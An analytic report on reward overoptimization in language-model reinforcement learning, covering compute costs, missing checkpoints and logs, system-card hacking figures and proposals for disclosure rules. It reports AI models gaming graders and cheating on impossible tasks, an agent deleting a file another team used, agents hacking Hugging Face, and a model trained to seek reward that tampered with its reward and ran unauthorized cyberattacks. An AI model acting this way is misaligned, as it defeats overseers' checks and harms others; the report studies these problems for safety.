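Small developers also tend to stop early. The released model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) had only 40 steps of reinforcement learning, which used 763 of the about 53,000 GPU-hours spent on the whole model. In the medical run with rubric rewards, gold reward peaked around step 240, so a 40-step run may well end long before there is any decline to measure.

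### How much compute a frontier run uses

Frontier labs don't publish how much reinforcement learning compute individual runs use, so any figure for 2026 is a rough estimate. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that labs generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. Lambert cites a more recent SemiAnalysis estimate in which post-training and reinforcement learning grow from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in the last quarter of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%.

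Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. If 55% of their combined spending goes to post-training and reinforcement learning, that comes to about $12 billion a quarter. Most of that probably pays for experiments. If a tenth goes to the final runs of released models, as in OpenAI's 2024 research budget, those runs cost about $1.2 billion a quarter.

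A second estimate starts from a single model. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Suppose that a model used the full 10^26 and that reinforcement learning took half. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested roughly that split for Grok 4. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, which gives

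GPU-hours = 5 × 10^25 / (9.89 × 10^14 × utilization × 3,600)

or 70 to 280 million H800 hours. That is 700 to 2,800 times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero used, at a cost of roughly $100 million to $840 million. (Their appendix uses a lower utilization, which would raise both figures.) Many models probably need much less, and newer chips do more work per dollar, so this is closer to a ceiling than a typical cost. But even a tenth of the low end is four times what Xiaomi spent.

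The gap between frontier labs and outsiders may keep growing. Shen and colleagues studied how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased for a chess model with 20 million parameters. If larger models behave the same way, labs with growing budgets have good reason to keep shifting compute toward reinforcement learning, the stage of training that outsiders are least able to copy.

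Outside frontier labs, the money to rent chips is scarcer than the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half.

### What open weights leave out

When a developer publishes only a model's final weights, researchers get one point on the overoptimization curve. To find the peak, they also need checkpoints from before and after it. They need the reward model or grader to measure the proxy reward or continue the run. They need the training prompts in their original order to repeat the recipe, and the logs to see when the developer changed the reward or restarted from an earlier checkpoint. To measure KL, they also need the starting policy, which is often an intermediate model that the developer never released.

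Recent training methods make final weights even less informative. Lambert says developers now train several specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to imitate them all. Xiaomi introduced this approach with MiMo-V2-Flash, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it. Any overoptimization would have happened mostly in the specialists, so the final model's distance from its starting point would be a poor measure of how strongly each reward was optimized.

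The best exception is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025 at 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with the data, code and checkpoints from every stage of training. Outsiders can therefore have people rate its checkpoints, or they can continue its reinforcement learning with the same recipe. They would probably have to continue the training to see the model get worse, since developers try to stop before that happens.

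Other releases provide only some of the data a test needs. *MiMo-V2.6* includes costs and batch sizes, which are useful for planning a test but can't replace checkpoints. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports GPU-hours for the runs that led to the released model, but not for discarded runs or side experiments. This is a normal way to report compute, but a collapse in gold reward is a likely reason to discard a run, so a record of only the successful runs would make overoptimization look rarer than it is.

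*SimHack* plans to release the answers, rewards and detected hacks from every step of its 325 runs. Anyone could then score the answers with a different gold measure and fit curves without training anything. To plot those curves against KL, they would also need each answer's probability under the current and starting policies, or the weights to calculate it.

### Why developers keep the data to themselves

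Training past the peak looks to a developer like paying to make a model worse. If a run costs $100 million and its peak comes at the last step, a branch that continues to nearly twice as many steps costs nearly $100 million more. The extra training produces a policy that nobody should deploy and occupies chips that could be training the next model.

This is a good reason not to run the branch on the largest model, but a weaker reason never to run it. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models the companies never released and other research. A developer with such a budget could afford a branch on a medium-sized policy. Some labs have probably already seen plenty of declines when runs went wrong.

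The reluctance to publish is probably the bigger obstacle. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the cost of a model goes into working out what to do, a competitor who learns the answer can copy the result for a fraction of the price. A curve of gold reward against compute would show rivals how efficiently a lab trains and how far its rewards can be trusted. Ord notes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that companies often treat training curves for their best models as confidential, and that OpenAI left the absolute compute figures off its chart of o1's training. Ord had to estimate how reinforcement learning scales by measuring slopes on published charts. Replying to Ord, Epoch AI called the data thin and argued that efficiency has probably improved a lot since o1 and o3.

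Reward design is just as valuable. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). At current prices for individual tasks, the collection could be worth a great deal to a rival. Publishing it would expose its flaws, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Publication could also make later models less safe, because they might read the graders during pretraining and learn how to exploit them.

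Labs do sometimes publish data that could help competitors, though. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's own curve and remarked that "labs rarely share this kind of data" (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

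Those pretraining loss curves don't cover overoptimization, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The disclosures set an encouraging precedent, but they contain no evidence about where gold reward peaks.

### What outsiders can already do

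A fair objection is that outsiders haven't used the access they have. Olmo 3 has been available for a year, and a test on a 4-billion-parameter policy costs less than many laboratory instruments. Labs and outsiders working together have also produced results that neither would have published alone, such as the study of four o3 checkpoints by OpenAI and Apollo Research. In principle, these partial tests could settle whether fits from small runs transfer over the first few orders of magnitude, well before anyone tries a frontier run.

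A university group could run the minimal sweep for less than $30,000 if the answers are short. It should also budget for evaluation, because locating a peak requires frequent validation, and *What Broke & Why* puts the overhead of validating a policy on multi-turn tasks at 40% to 70%. The cheapest useful project involves no training. The group could pay raters to compare Olmo 3's saved checkpoints and see whether the raters' preferences follow the reward.

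Academics can also get more compute by working inside a company. Khatri, of the University of Texas at Austin, did the ScaleRL work at Meta, and *SimHack*'s first author, from the University of Illinois, did that research at Google Research. But Khatri and colleagues warn that reliance on large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community," and a few placements at companies won't change that.

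A public compute programme could pay for the full sweep. The sweep's 662,000 GB200 GPU-hours would cost $1 million to $2 million at H800 prices, and probably a few times more in practice. The programme would have to give one team a large block of GPUs for weeks, because dozens of small grants can't be combined into one long run. In return, it could require the team to train past the peak and release every checkpoint, reward and log, including those from failed runs. Lambert thinks the shrinking access to frontier-style post-training can be solved, but only with a lot of funding and commitment.

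An outside evaluator would need lab access to test a frontier run itself, but wouldn't need to train anything. They could keep the gold measure and its prompts secret from the developer, score the checkpoints, arrange the human comparisons and check the results against a registered forecast. They could then publish the forecast's error without revealing the reward or the amount of compute. Anthropic's proposals for pacing AI development already include independent evaluators with access to labs' internal processes, according to Radar Digital.

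Such an evaluator would still depend on the developer to save the checkpoints and pay for a branch past the peak, and nobody else could repeat the test. Before the run starts, the two should agree on the evaluator's right to publish, because the developer will have the most reason to object if the forecast fails.

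## What developers could report about their training runs

Developers could publish useful evidence without waiting for an outside evaluator. They already release system cards, which describe a company's own safety tests of a model, and recent cards include figures on reward hacking. But those figures mostly describe finished models, and plotting an overoptimization curve requires measurements from several points during training.

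### What system cards contain now

For its April 2026 card, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, the model cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0%, or 37.5% when discouraged. On impossible tasks that involve operating a graphical interface, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% with a neutral prompt to 3.8% with one that discouraged hacking, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

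Those tests were separate from the training environments, but Anthropic's June card included a measurement from training itself. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden signs that the model had detected it was being graded. This figure is a single average, so a rate that rose steadily from 4% to 44% would produce the same result as a constant one, though only the rising rate would be a warning about longer runs.

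*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has sections on reward hacking during training, impossible tasks and the model's remarks about graders. Anthropic's overall rating of alignment risk rose from "very low" in the June card (Anthropic, 2026) to "low" in November. The change shows that Anthropic has become more worried, but readers can't check the ratings against a training curve. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would lead a reader to expect much better behavior than the author saw in practice.

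The Qwen team at Alibaba has published a plot that comes closer to what a test needs. The plot, which Rogero reproduces, shows scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, against training steps, with and without a blocker that stops one kind of cheating. Such a plot shows how much of a rising score depends on the exploit and when the two lines separate. It still lacks a measure of how far the policy moved and a forecast to compare the results with.

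### What outside tests add

Independent tests make models from different companies easier to compare. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as searching server logs or building a data pipeline, that had both an honest solution and a shortcut. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%.

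The design implies about 180 scored tasks per model (40 single tasks and 140 steps in chains), so the two DeepSeek percentages would correspond to 1 and 25 exploits. Reinforcement learning is the obvious possible explanation for this large difference, although the two models' post-training also differed in other ways. Because the comparison only covers the models at the end of training, it doesn't show whether hacking appeared early in R1-Zero's training and leveled off or was still rising when DeepSeek stopped.

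The exploit rate also depends on the test. When Thaman closed off the easy shortcuts, the rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, with no loss of task success. Those figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that post-training suppresses hacking only while an honest solution is achievable.

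In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with a larger spread. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's reward hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a file that another team was still using. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

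| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These numbers are useful to a company choosing an agent, but much less useful for predicting how more training would change any of these models.

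### Why a finished model's score can't locate the peak

If a developer publishes only the final gold reward, readers can't tell whether the policy is before or past the peak, because a curve that rises and then falls passes through most values twice. For example, the reinforcement learning form with the coefficients from the example registration, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, peaks at a gold reward of 4.0. A policy with a gold reward of 3.0 could be at a distance of 7.6 (a KL of about 58 nats), with plenty left to gain, or at 36 (about 1,300 nats), far past the peak.

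A hacking rate is even harder to interpret, because hacking doesn't always lower gold reward. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 copied its answers from a file it had found. The benchmark logged an exploit but also marked the result as correct.

Developers also keep training models after the stage in which hacking appears. A model might cheat constantly during reinforcement learning on code and then stop after a short round of safety training, so the released version would score well on Gray Swan's test. That score would be accurate for the released model, but it wouldn't reflect the earlier cheating, which a forecaster needs to know about.

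### A minimum report

A developer could report about a page of numbers for each major reinforcement learning run. The most important would be the proxy reward and a gold reward that training never used, both measured at fixed fractions of the planned run, such as every quarter. The developer should set these fractions in advance so that it can't pick the most flattering checkpoints later. It needs to report both scores because a flat gold reward could mean either that training has stalled, in which case the proxy is flat too, or that training is still raising the proxy without raising the gold reward.

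Developers should also report each checkpoint's distance from the starting policy, preferably as KL divergence. Without it, readers can't tell whether a late peak in gold reward came from a better training reward or from a policy that moved more slowly. If a run mixes several kinds of task, developers should report KL and gold reward separately for each kind. Developers that train specialists first should report on those specialists.

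Developers can report compute as a multiple of the largest run used to fit the curve. Readers can see from a figure such as "thirty times" how far the forecast extrapolated, which is what matters for transfer, without learning the budget. Policy size and number of steps need separate multiples.

Developers should report any change to the reward and the share of prompts it affected, since the original forecast assumed the old reward. Such changes can be drastic. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning in August 2026 after examining what its models were learning from their environments.

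Developers should report the forecast exactly as they registered it, along with the rule for ending the run. A run that ended because the release date had arrived, for example, may never have tested the forecast.

Developers will least want to report failed runs, but leaving them out can make the rest of the report misleading. If a method has a 30% chance of matching any one run by luck, a developer that trains five and reports only the best match will have a success to show 83% of the time. The report should therefore count every run started under the registered plan and explain why any of them ended early. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* offers some precedent for publishing bad runs. It describes how Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable, and reports that in simulated tests the model carried out unauthorized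 cyberattacks and tampered with its reward.

Developers could report most of this with little extra work, because their training logs already contain the proxy reward, the compute and the changes. The gold scores and the branch past the peak would take more work.

### An invented example

All figures in this table are invented. They describe a run whose developer used the example registration, stopped training the main policy at a distance of 15, and kept training a branch for measurement. Rewards are in standard deviations above the starting policy.

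| Invented data, by share of the planned run | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 150% (branch) | 200% (branch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, as a multiple of the largest fitted run | 8 | 15 | 23 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| KL from the starting policy (nats) | 14 | 56 | 127 | 225 | 506 | 900 |
| Proxy reward | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| Gold reward, forecast | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
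| Gold reward, measured by a held-out model | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| People who preferred this checkpoint to the one at 50% | | | | 56% | | 40% |

The imaginary developer would add a few lines reporting that the reward didn't change and that the forecast put the peak at 403 nats, while more frequent evaluations found it at 210. The developer would also report that one earlier attempt at the large run ended at 35% of its planned length when gold reward collapsed, and that 2 of the 20 small runs ended early for the same reason.

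At the end of the main run, gold reward is about 10% below the prediction, so this forecast looks only slightly optimistic. In the branch, at twice the planned length, gold reward is nearly 40% below the forecast, even though the proxy kept rising. The peak fell outside the 80% interval but inside the 95% one, so under the registered rule the forecast did poorly but did not fail. The collapsed attempt would worry a careful reader more than any number in the table, because no smooth curve predicted it.

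### Trade secrets

Companies have commercial reasons to keep training curves private, and a minimum report has to work around them. One way is to publish the curve without its units. Let x be the distance as a fraction of the forecast peak distance, and divide gold reward by its forecast peak. At the peak, α − β log d equals β, so the reinforcement learning form becomes

gold reward / forecast peak = x(1 − log x)

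Both coefficients cancel out. The best-of-n form similarly becomes x(2 − x). A developer could publish points on these axes without revealing its KL, its compute or how fast its reward climbs, and readers could still check whether the points lie on the curve. In the invented example, the main run ends at x = 0.75, where the formula gives 96% of the forecast peak and the measured value was 87%. At the end of the branch, the formula gives 89% and the measured value was 55%.

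The developer has to divide by the forecast peak, fixed in advance. If it divided by the peak it actually observed, every curve would reach 100% at x = 1 and a bad forecast would look perfect. A reader couldn't use the normalized version to refit the coefficients or to compare the size of the gains at two companies.

Developers could also publish the full figures late. Delay makes the figures less valuable to competitors, but it also makes them less useful for safety because new models now come out so quickly. Anthropic's June model had a successor by September 1, the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and another in November. With a six-month delay, the curve for the June model would have come out after both. That would still be soon enough to test whether fits from small runs transfer, because that question is about the method and goes out of date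 more slowly than any one model.

The developer could instead show the full figures to an auditor and publish only the normalized ones. Recent investigations offer a model. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it also planned an independent review by METR. Checking one page of numbers against training logs should take less time than reconstructing a hack.

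An auditor needs complete records, and even a willing developer can miss some. Anthropic searched its transcripts for cases in which a model had reached the internet during testing, but it overlooked a set that contained a fourth incident. It found that set only while gathering material for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments. Searching training records on that scale is therefore possible, but an auditor should be able to choose samples from the logs instead of relying on the developer's selection.

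### Gaming the reported score

Once customers and regulators read the gold score, developers will want it to look good. They might choose data, rewards or checkpoints that raise it, and it would gradually turn into another proxy. A team that compares ten training recipes and keeps the one with the best gold score is already optimizing it, even if nobody cheats.

The usual protection is to have an outside evaluator keep the gold measure secret, as Gray Swan does with its benchmark items. Secrecy isn't enough if the developer gets a score for every checkpoint, because it can select checkpoints by score without seeing the prompts. The evaluator should therefore withhold the scores until the run ends.

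A developer still needs some gold measure during training to know when to stop, so the simplest approach is to use two. The developer uses its own gold score to decide when to stop, and the evaluator later scores the same saved checkpoints with a second, sealed measure. If the developer's score peaks much later than the sealed score, training has probably been partly optimized against the developer's measure, and that finding would also be worth publishing.

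### Comparing one developer with another

Two honest reports could still be impossible to compare, because each company would use its own gold measure, starting policy and mixture of tasks. Hacking rates already have this problem. Opus 4.6 cheated on 24.0% of Anthropic's impossible interface tasks and 45.0% of its impossible coding problems. On an early version of a third test, MirrorCode, the evaluator METR found that the model tried to hack in about 80% of attempts, as Rogero recounts. If one company reported 24% and another reported 80%, the difference would mostly reflect the tests they used.

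It would help if developers all ran a shared reference task, in which each took the same prompts and open reward model, trained its own policy on them with its usual algorithm, and continued well past the peak. One outside body would hold the gold measure. Since every developer would use the same reward model, differences in the peak would come from the policies and training methods. Results from several companies would also cover a range of policy sizes that no university can reach. Because the task would be separate from any product, publishing its full curve would reveal much less than publishing the curve from a production run.

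The task should have several difficulty levels, since Thaman's low-scoring models cheated more as the work got harder. It would also need replacing periodically, before developers learned to tune for it. It can't substitute for the production run, whose rewards may have flaws that the shared reward model lacks, so it would work best as an addition to the minimum report, as when a laboratory measures a standard sample alongside its own.

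### What the rules require

Neither of the two main sets of rules for frontier developers requires them to report a training curve. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A policy trained past its gold-reward peak will usually cause far less harm than that.

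SB 53 counts compute from reinforcement learning toward the 10^26-operation threshold that helps determine whether the law applies, but it doesn't require developers to disclose what happened during a reinforcement learning run. The threshold may also leave out important models. Radar Digital reported that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. If that figure includes reinforcement learning, the law doesn't require release reports for those models, although Anthropic publishes system cards for them.

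European rules require developers to disclose more about training, mostly in private. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, main design choices and what they designed the model to optimize, and to give the documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. This plausibly covers reward design. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, which is a tenth of California's threshold.

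The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. For models with systemic risk, it adds a report to the AI Office that must explain how the company developed the model and why the remaining risks are acceptable. Signatories also commit to lighter evaluations at set points during development, which they can define by training compute. These evaluations could measure gold reward at fixed fractions of a run, but the code focuses on systemic risks and lets developers choose the evaluations. The public gets at most a summary, with sensitive commercial information removed.

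SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A large developer could therefore make reporting its training curves a legal duty, without new legislation, by committing to the minimum report in its framework. It could drop the commitment later, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.
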